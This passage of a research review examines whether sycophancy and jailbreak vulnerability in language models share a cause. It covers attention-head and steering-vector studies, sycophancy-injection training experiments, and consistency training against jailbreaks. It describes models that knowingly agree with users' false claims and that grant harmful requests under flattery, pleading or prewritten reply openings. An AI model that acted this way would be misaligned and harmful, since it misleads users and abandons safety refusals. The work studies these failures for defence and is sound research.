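The fit also varied by model. A straight line through a plot of S against I separated compliance from resistance with 86% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, 90% for InternLM3-8B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best line for InternLM was roughly S = 0.87I − 7, which is far from S = I. By that line, a true answer with a lead of 10 would lose once pressure raised the wrong answer's score by only 1.7. Pressure may also have lowered the true answer's score, and S doesn't measure that drop.

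Zhang and Chen's evidence for a shared process is a correlation and a set of plots. Across 15 models, differences in sycophancy accounted for 31% of the variation in conformity, a moderate relationship. In the medical image models that Guo and colleagues tested, authority and consensus had almost no correlation. The plots show the activations of three models reduced to two dimensions. In two of the models, authority and consensus clearly move the activations in similar directions. In InternLM, authority moves them mostly along one axis and consensus mostly along the other. Zhang and Chen still call these directions similar because the angle between them is acute, which only means it is below 90 degrees. They give no cosine values and didn't test whether altering the activations changed behaviour.

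Similar movement may also come from surface features of the prompts. Aamir and Bin Adil found a direction for the presence of each of four kinds of pushback, and the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. The directions were clearest in the first layers, where much of the resemblance probably came from the length and format of the added text. A fair test of a shared "compliance subspace" (Zhang and Chen's term) would include equally long neutral text as a control.

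The results suggest, at most, that two kinds of pressure make models accept wrong answers in similar ways. The tests didn't include harmful requests, so they don't show whether the same process weakens refusals.

### Sycophancy and lying

There is better evidence that sycophancy shares components with lying than with jailbreaks. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of 12 open models by how differently they responded to a user's wrong and correct beliefs, then ranked them again using false and true statements that didn't come from a user.

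The top heads on the two lists overlapped by 40–87%, with a median of 67%. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Silencing those 13 raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and barely affected the model's accuracy when it judged statements on their own. Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's mistake and agree anyway.

That conclusion is plausible, but the heads' effect varies between models. Silencing the equivalent heads in Qwen3-8B reduced sycophancy by 61 points instead of raising it. The overlap may also come mainly from checking whether a claim is true, which both tasks require, rather than from producing agreement. When Pandey replaced the lying task with one that didn't involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell from 13 heads to 5.

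Llama 70B's update from version 3.1 to 3.3 fits this reading. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap between the two lists fell only from 79% to 71%. Training seems to have changed how the model acted on the error signal while leaving most of the signal's machinery in place. A model could similarly detect the harm in a persuasion attack and still comply, but Pandey compared sycophancy with lying, not with refusal.

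Pandey also found that agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same heads as agreement on facts, even though the directions were nearly at right angles. Two behaviours can therefore share components without sharing a direction. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier directions for truthfulness, and inferred that the mechanisms are related but distinct. That may be true of the directions, but the mechanisms could still share many of the same heads.

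In the same study, Genadi and colleagues identified sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B with 99.6% accuracy from the main activations that pass from layer to layer. Yet steering those activations raised the model's accuracy after pushback only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, raised it to 53.6%. Steering the heads also worked much better in Llama 3.2 3B. If social pressure acts through a handful of heads, comparing sycophancy and refusal directions in the main activations could miss what the two share.

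### Does the sycophancy direction oppose refusal?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two failures. The researchers steered six open models towards various behaviours and measured how often attacks succeeded. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased the attack success rate. The sycophancy directions also pointed partly against the refusal direction, as (3, 1) does against (−2, 1) in the earlier example.

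The angle between a steering direction and refusal seems to matter. In five of the six models, the more a steering direction opposed refusal, the more it raised the success of an attack that dictates the opening of the reply (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95). This is evidence of a connection between the two failures, because steering towards agreement also weakened refusals, by an amount that the angle largely predicted.

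This result doesn't show a common weakness to social pressure, for three reasons. Steering towards "self-awareness" had the same kind of effect, so opposing refusal isn't unique to sycophancy. The attacks were technical, with no flattery or emotional appeals. And when Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success shrank by only 11–25%, so most of the effect did not depend on that part. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

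A cosine near zero would not have shown that the mechanisms were separate either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B with directions that other researchers had found by having models play general roles. In Gemma, the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate directions reduced a measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a direction built to target sycophancy, and in Qwen 98% as much. Yet their cosines with the purpose-built direction were all between −0.17 and 0.17.

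Two perpendicular pushes can have the same effect. If a later component sums two numbers and the model disagrees when the total is high, then adding (1, 0) to the pair works as well as adding (0, 1). Kelkar and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish separate mechanisms. Part of the effect may not depend on the direction, since random pushes of the same size also reduced Qwen's sycophancy on average. A cosine as small as 0.17 would also be well above chance in a space of 5,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude.

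### How to measure the overlap directly

A direct test would use one model and two sets of prompts: factual questions that the model reliably answers correctly and harmful requests that it reliably refuses. The researcher would add the same flattery, claims of authority or pleas to both sets and keep the cases where the response changed. For each case, they would copy one attention head's activations from the original prompt into the run on the pressured prompt, and measure how much this restored the correct answer or refusal. Repeating this for every head would rank the heads separately for each failure.

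In a model with 1,000 attention heads, two unrelated top-30 lists would share about one head by chance (30 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.9). A fair baseline is higher because some heads are active in almost every task. Pandey found an overlap of 4 to 7 times chance even with unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment. The researcher would therefore need a comparison task, such as the same prompts with neutral text added.

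The same head can carry different information in different tasks, so the decisive test is whether the results transfer. The researcher would identify the important heads using only the factual questions, then restore those heads while the model reads the harmful requests under pressure. If the refusals returned, and restoring other heads didn't bring them back, the two failures would share machinery for giving way. The researcher would also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests, since the change might only have made it refuse everything. It would also help to measure whether the pressure had made the harmful requests look safer.

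There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, but the methods already exist. Pandey's ranking could use refusal in place of lying, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu have identified circuits for both behaviours in the same model. They could start by counting the connections that the circuits share, then repeat the search using prompts in which users flatter and plead, instead of prompts that instruct the model to be sycophantic.

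## Does changing one failure change the other?

If sycophancy and jailbreaks have a common cause in social pressure, the models that most readily drop correct answers under pressure should also most readily grant harmful requests under it. Training that makes a model less sycophantic should also make its refusals harder to overcome with flattery or pleading. The second prediction is the better test because a training experiment can change one thing and keep the rest the same, whereas models from different developers differ in many ways.

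### Comparisons across models

Models differ widely in sycophancy. In the PARROT test, Celebi and colleagues found that 22 models followed an invented expert's false claim on 4% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. Those models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still vary. *FIGS* (2026), which tests longer conversations, found severe sycophancy in 81 of 390 samples for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12 of 390 for GPT-6-Astra.

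With differences this large, a strong link to persuasion attacks should be easy to detect. But no published study appears to have correlated models' scores on a test like PARROT with how often persuasion attacks succeed against the same models.

A correlation between the two failures across models would also be hard to interpret, because more capable models tend to do better on many tests at once. In the PARROT results, the correlation between a model's accuracy without pressure and its follow rate is about −0.84. Suppose that attack success had a correlation of −0.7 with accuracy. If accuracy were the only thing linking the two failures, their expected correlation would be (−0.84) × (−0.7), or about 0.59. A researcher who found that correlation might wrongly conclude that the failures share a weakness.

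The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal accuracy:

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two failures, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with accuracy. An observed correlation of 0.59 would shrink to zero, while one of 0.80 would shrink to about 0.55, which would still be decent evidence of a connection.

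In PARROT, less accurate models appear more sycophantic partly because the follow rate includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. But the gap is just as wide on questions the models first answered correctly. GPT-5 switched to the expert's answer on 0.6% of these and Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 92%.

Accuracy also leaves a lot unexplained. GPT-4o mini answered only 65% of the exam questions correctly without pressure, but gave up just 7% of its correct answers under pressure from false experts. DeepSeek's chat model got 81% right and gave up 37% of them. GPT-4o mini was also the model in the Wharton group's first study, where citing a famous expert got it to grant the request about lidocaine, a restricted drug, almost every time. This is only one model, and the two appeals to authority were quite different, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect from a single general weakness.

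The relationship with capability may even reverse under a different measure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared six languages within each model. The models tended to show more "true sycophancy" in the languages where they were more accurate. This measure is meant to exclude answer switches caused by gaps in knowledge. The choice of sycophancy test also matters, because a study that used only one could easily miss a real link with jailbreaks, or find a link that holds for only one form of sycophancy. Celebi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, whose four tests had correlations below 0.3 with one another.

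Safety training is another confounder in comparisons across models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a mean jailbreak vulnerability of 0.25 with one set of safety data and 0.49 with another. A developer's choice of refusal examples could therefore substantially change a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks without affecting its sycophancy.

### Two correlations that come close

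*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours related to alignment, such as strategic deception and the handling of harmful instructions from a developer. One general factor accounted for about 60% of the variation, and scores on 36 of the 37 behaviours rose with it. This factor might simply reflect capability, a concern the paper acknowledges, or it might reflect how much effort each developer puts into safety. Either way, if nearly all good behaviours improve together, a correlation between resisting sycophancy and resisting jailbreaks would reveal little about social pressure.

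*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured both failures in the same responses. Eight Gemini models answered 350 prompts, some of which asked for praise or agreement and some for help with something unethical. Across 8,830 responses, sycophancy and failure to refuse had a rank correlation of 0.36.

This is weak evidence for a common cause. The correlation is between responses, so it doesn't show whether the more sycophantic models also refused less. One language model assigned both scores, and the top of its sycophancy scale covered enthusiastic support for a user's "false/harmful premise". A response that complied with a harmful request could therefore score badly on both scales for the same reason. About two-thirds of the responses came from models with added instructions not to accept false premises, and those instructions could have improved both scores.

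The differences between types of prompt suggest the opposite. Without added instructions, the average sycophancy score was 3.27 out of 5 when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities and 1.72 when they asked for help with something unethical. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15 on the demands for praise. A model can evidently flatter people readily and still refuse most unethical requests, although these requests didn't flatter the model to persuade it, as a persuasion attack would.

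Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these problems. Celebi and colleagues tested two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the training that turned them into assistants. The follow rate fell by 12.6 percentage points in the 0.8B model and by 27.3 in the 2B model. But accuracy also rose, by 3.1 and 10.8 points, so capability and sycophancy again changed together. To separate them, researchers need to change sycophancy on purpose.

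### Injecting sycophancy during training

Wang and colleagues did this in September 2026 with three Qwen3.5 base models of 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In some runs, they also added a sycophancy direction to the model's activations throughout training, then removed it before testing.

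Adding a sycophancy direction to a model while it writes makes its answers more sycophantic, but adding the same direction during training makes the finished model less sycophantic. Matching the training answers requires a certain amount of sycophancy. If the added direction supplies some of it, training doesn't have to change the weights as much, so the model is less sycophantic once the direction is removed.

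The paper illustrates this with a simple calculation. Let a be the sycophancy that the weights themselves supply, a₀ its value before training, T the total that the training answers call for, and β the injected amount. Training looks for the a that minimises

(w/2)(a + β − T)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the importance of matching the training answers and ρ is the model's resistance to change. The solution is

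a = (w(T − β) + ρa₀) / (w + ρ)

Suppose a₀ = 0, T = 10, w = 3 and ρ = 1. The weights end up supplying 7.5 without injection, 4.5 with β = 4, and 10.5 with β = −4. Negative injection should therefore leave a model more sycophantic than ordinary training would.

The experiments matched this pattern at modest strengths. To check whether the choice of feature mattered, the researchers repeated the training with three random features per model. Averaged over three strengths, training with negative injection of the sycophancy feature made the 2B model 36.8 percentage points more sycophantic than training with positive injection. The gap was 6.5 points in the 9B model and 41.0 in the 35B. The largest gaps for a random feature were 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 points, respectively. At higher strengths, though, random features could reduce sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the sycophancy feature did.

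### Less sycophancy, about the same direct refusal

The researchers then gave the models 296 clearly harmful requests with no added pressure. They counted any answer that provided usable help as harmful compliance, even if it came with a warning.

In the 35B model, positive injection cut sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, from 345 of 400 test answers to 131. Direct refusal rose by only 1.7 points, from 237 requests to 242. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and direct refusal by 7.1. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less. Negative injection made all three models more sycophantic, but direct refusal didn't change in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B and fell modestly in the 2B.

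Random features sometimes raised direct refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the 1.7-point gain may be unrelated to sycophancy. These results are good evidence that a model can become much less sycophantic without becoming better at refusing harmful requests.

However, they don't rule out a common weakness to social pressure. A plain request contains no flattery or pleading, so it can't reveal whether a model gives in to them. The clearest prediction of a shared cause is about what happens when the user adds pressure.

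### Refusal under pressure

For the second test, Wang and colleagues added a short passage to each of the same 296 requests, using praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused. "With injection" means the same sycophantic training with the sycophancy feature added.

| Model | Direct: base | Direct: sycophantic training | Direct: with injection | Pressure: base | Pressure: sycophantic training | Pressure: with injection |
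|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| 9B | 87.2 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 90.9 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| 35B | 88.9 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

Sycophantic training lowered the rate of refusal under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points. The selected models with injection then refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often under pressure than the models without it. In the 35B model, this increase recovered about 95% of the loss.

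Pressure made all three base models refuse more often, by 23.3 points in the 2B model and by 3 to 4 points in the others, so the added text didn't work as an attack on them. It may have made the requests look more suspicious, or it may have prompted refusals by mentioning them. After sycophantic training, the same text lowered refusal by 12.8 points in the 9B model and 16.2 in the 35B. This reversal is more interesting than the overall losses because it suggests that training changed how the two larger models responded to the pressure itself. In the 2B model, pressure still raised refusal after training, but by less.

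Some of the losses were unrelated to pressure, since direct refusal also fell by 8 to 9 points in the larger models. Subtracting the change in direct refusal leaves additional losses under pressure of 7.8, 16.6 and 19.3 points.

A comparison of individual requests supports the recovery. For each model, the researchers took the requests that the versions trained with and without injection both refused when asked plainly, then counted how often each version gave harmful help under pressure. The rate was 12.6, 12.2 and 23.0 percentage points lower with injection in the three models, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Of the 235 such requests for the 35B model, 54 got harmful help only from the version trained without injection, and none got it only from the version trained with injection. The recovery is therefore real for these particular versions of the models, but it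 is less clear that reduced sycophancy caused it.

### Social cues or orders to comply?

All four pressure passages include a request for a direct answer, and two include an explicit instruction not to refuse. A model could respond to these instructions without being affected by the praise or disappointment around them.

The models started as base models, and half of their training data was ordinary instruction examples, so fine-tuning may have simply taught them to follow instructions. That would weaken refusals most when the prompt contained an order to comply, which is roughly what happened. The injection also applied to the instruction examples, so it could have interfered with learning to follow instructions in general. The study has no comparison model trained on the same instructions with independent answers in place of the sycophantic ones. Such a model would show how much of the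 drop in refusals came from sycophancy.

The pressure passages would need a similar control. Researchers could write one set of prompts with only the order to comply and another with only the social cue. If sycophantic training lowered refusal just as much when the prompt contained only the order, the result would be more about obedience than social pressure.

### Which versions of the models?

The results for direct refusal and pressure refusal come mostly from different injection strengths. The main test of direct refusal used strengths of 5, 40 and 5 for the 2B, 9B and 35B models, whereas the pressure test used 10, 80 and 30. We therefore can't conclude from the main results that the same reduction in sycophancy improves pressure refusal without changing direct refusal.

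The table above avoids this problem by using the same versions for both kinds of refusal, and its results are more mixed. In the 2B model, injection raised direct refusal by 33.8 points, almost twice its effect on pressure refusal, but at half that strength direct refusal fell by 7.1 points. This swing looks more like a general disturbance of a small model than a smooth effect of reduced sycophancy. In the 9B and 35B models, the gain did appear mainly under pressure, and direct refusal changed by −1.7 and +5.4 points respectively.

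Wang and colleagues trained each model at 13 to 18 positive strengths and describe the positive settings used in the pressure test as exploratory. They give a rule for choosing the negative settings but no equally clear rule for the positive ones. If they looked at pressure refusal before choosing the positive settings, the recoveries would be overstated. The negative settings are a weak check because, for the 2B and 9B models, they deliberately picked ones with about the same sycophancy as ordinary training.

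Broken output probably doesn't explain the gains. Repetitive or unclear answers made up at most 3.25% of the selected models' responses on the sycophancy test, and such answers don't count as refusals in the tests of harmful requests.

A bigger problem is that the study reports results with random features for sycophancy and direct refusal, but not for refusal under pressure. The 35B model's setting in the pressure test was six times as strong as in the direct test, and at high strengths random features had matched the chosen feature's effect on sycophancy. A random feature might therefore have recovered just as much refusal, so the recovery can't be attributed to the sycophancy feature in particular.

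### Did the training answers include harmful help?

A more basic uncertainty is whether the 1,000 sycophantic answers used for training covered the same seven areas as the answers used to find the feature, which the data appendix doesn't specify. To find the feature, the researchers had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same requests, in areas such as bad plans, false beliefs and biased judgments. One area was harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer goes along with the request and the independent one keeps to a safety boundary.

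If they did so equally, about 143 of them responded to harmful requests, and some probably complied. Training would then have taught harmful compliance directly, alongside flattery and agreement. The loss of refusal would be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence on whether sycophancy on harmless subjects also makes a model easier to jailbreak. The drop in direct refusal in the two larger models is consistent with this, though fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

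The same overlap affects other parts of the study. Harmful requests appeared in 57 of the 400 prompts used to measure sycophancy. They also appeared in a seventh of the pairs used to identify the sycophancy feature, so the feature may partly represent compliance with harm. Because the study's measures already had some connection between sycophancy and refusal built in, it is more striking that direct refusal hardly changed with sycophancy.

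A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same set of harmless questions, one with sycophantic answers and the other with independent answers. If the sycophantic copy then gave harmful help more often than the other copy under pressure, but not when asked plainly, sycophancy itself would be a good explanation.

### Training against one failure and testing the other

The opposite approach is to train a model to resist one failure and see whether it also resists the other. In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using consistency training.

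The sycophancy score is how much a misleading cue raises the chance that the model picks the answer the cue favours. The table shows this score divided by its value before training, so 1.00 means no change. Attack success is measured on ClearHarm, the set of plainly harmful requests. Frustration is how much distress the model displays, on a scale of 0 to 10, when users keep rejecting its answers. The last column shows how much more often the model complies when an attacker writes the first words of its reply.

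| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Attack success | Frustration | Effect of prewritten opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks cut the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training contained no sycophancy prompts. This is the most promising result for a common cause. But training against sycophancy barely changed attack success, which fell from 0.49 to 0.47.

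But the jailbreak training didn't reduce attack success on ClearHarm either. The success rate rose slightly, to 0.51. The drop in sycophancy therefore can't have come from a general resistance to jailbreaks, since the model didn't acquire one. The lack of improvement is surprising because Irpan and colleagues had used the same basic method on the same model to cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, for 500 steps, and used different jailbreak examples. Any of these choices might explain the difference.

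The lack of transfer in the other direction is also hard to interpret, because the two rows used different methods. The jailbreak training worked on the model's output, while the sycophancy training matched activations inside one type of component. Output training against sycophancy might have transferred better, or output training might reduce sycophancy whatever data it uses. A fair comparison would need both methods to be used on both failures.

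Training against either failure reduced the effect of prewritten openings from 0.52 to 0.34. A prewritten opening applies no social pressure, so this transfer is more consistent with models learning to resist misleading context in general than with a specific weakness to pressure from people.

### Problems with the transfer table

The last row is unusable as it stands because the paper contradicts itself. The main table and the discussion present the change from 0.49 to 0.87 as a rise in attack success, and the discussion suggests that a model trained to stay calm and keep engaging may do so with dangerous requests too. An appendix gives the same figures as the share of harmful requests refused and describes the change as a large improvement in safety. Training against frustration made the model either much easier or much harder to jailbreak, and the published numbers don't show which.

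If the appendix is correct, refusal rose by 38 percentage points, but sycophancy did not consistently fall. The model agreed with users' opinions slightly more often, in 94.3% of cases instead of 90.7%, though it resisted users' suggestions somewhat better on multiple-choice questions.

The appendix also reports a control in which training the same model on 1,868 unrelated instructions raised refusal by 16 points and resistance to sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions by 9 points. Some of the 9-point gain came from the model giving answers in a readable format more often. Because unrelated training can change both measures, the drop in sycophancy after jailbreak training needs the same control, which the transfer table doesn't include.

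The sycophancy column has a smaller discrepancy. The table gives 0.04 for training against sycophancy, but the results for individual models show that this training cut Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.267 to 0.039, a ratio of 0.15. The 0.04 may be the raw score. If the 0.42 were also a raw score, jailbreak training would have made the model more sycophantic. The paper's text describes the 0.42 as a reduction from 1.00, so the error is probably in one cell, but the table's central result deserves a check against the original data.

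Finally, the table covers only one model, and the effects of consistency training vary a lot between models. When Gautam and colleagues trained five models against jailbreaks with the output method, attack success on ClearHarm fell from 0.35 to 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in Gemma 3 4B. A method that trains attention patterns cut attack success by about half in both Gemma models but raised it from 0.06 to 0.27 in Qwen3 4B. Transfer from one failure to the other could easily vary as much between models.

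### Cause, mechanism and disposition

The sycophantic fine-tuning of the Qwen models is the most relevant evidence for a common cause in training. One set of examples made the models more sycophantic and made the larger two give in to pressure they had previously resisted. This suggests that a single part of training can produce both failures. It doesn't show that preference training does so in ordinary assistants, because these models learned from written answers, not ratings. And if some of those answers complied with harmful requests, the data may have taught two separate habits.

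This evidence gives less support to a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is shared, the sycophancy feature should protect refusals under pressure better than an equally strong random feature, but the Qwen study lacks that comparison. Transfer between behaviours also can't identify a mechanism by itself, because even one failure can respond to training through different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues found that three methods that train internal states against sycophancy shifted activations in similar directions, with average cosines of at least 0.75 at one of the middle layers, while output training shifted them in an unrelated direction.

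The researchers also tested whether both failures might occur because a wrapper draws the model's attention away from the request. Jailbreak wrappers did draw attention to themselves in three models, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Distraction alone therefore does not explain why a model complies, at least for these role-play jailbreaks.

Nobody has yet shown that sycophancy and jailbreaks rise and fall together across models, as we would expect if a single disposition caused both. Across versions of one model, sycophancy clearly varies separately from refusal of plain harmful requests. Sycophancy and refusal under pressure did move together in the Qwen versions that Wang and colleagues selected. If this held in general, the disposition would be a readiness to accommodate people who apply pressure, and wouldn't extend to plain harmful requests. The researchers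 have already trained dozens of versions with the sycophancy feature at different strengths, as well as versions with random features. Testing all of them under pressure would show whether the pattern holds beyond the selected versions.
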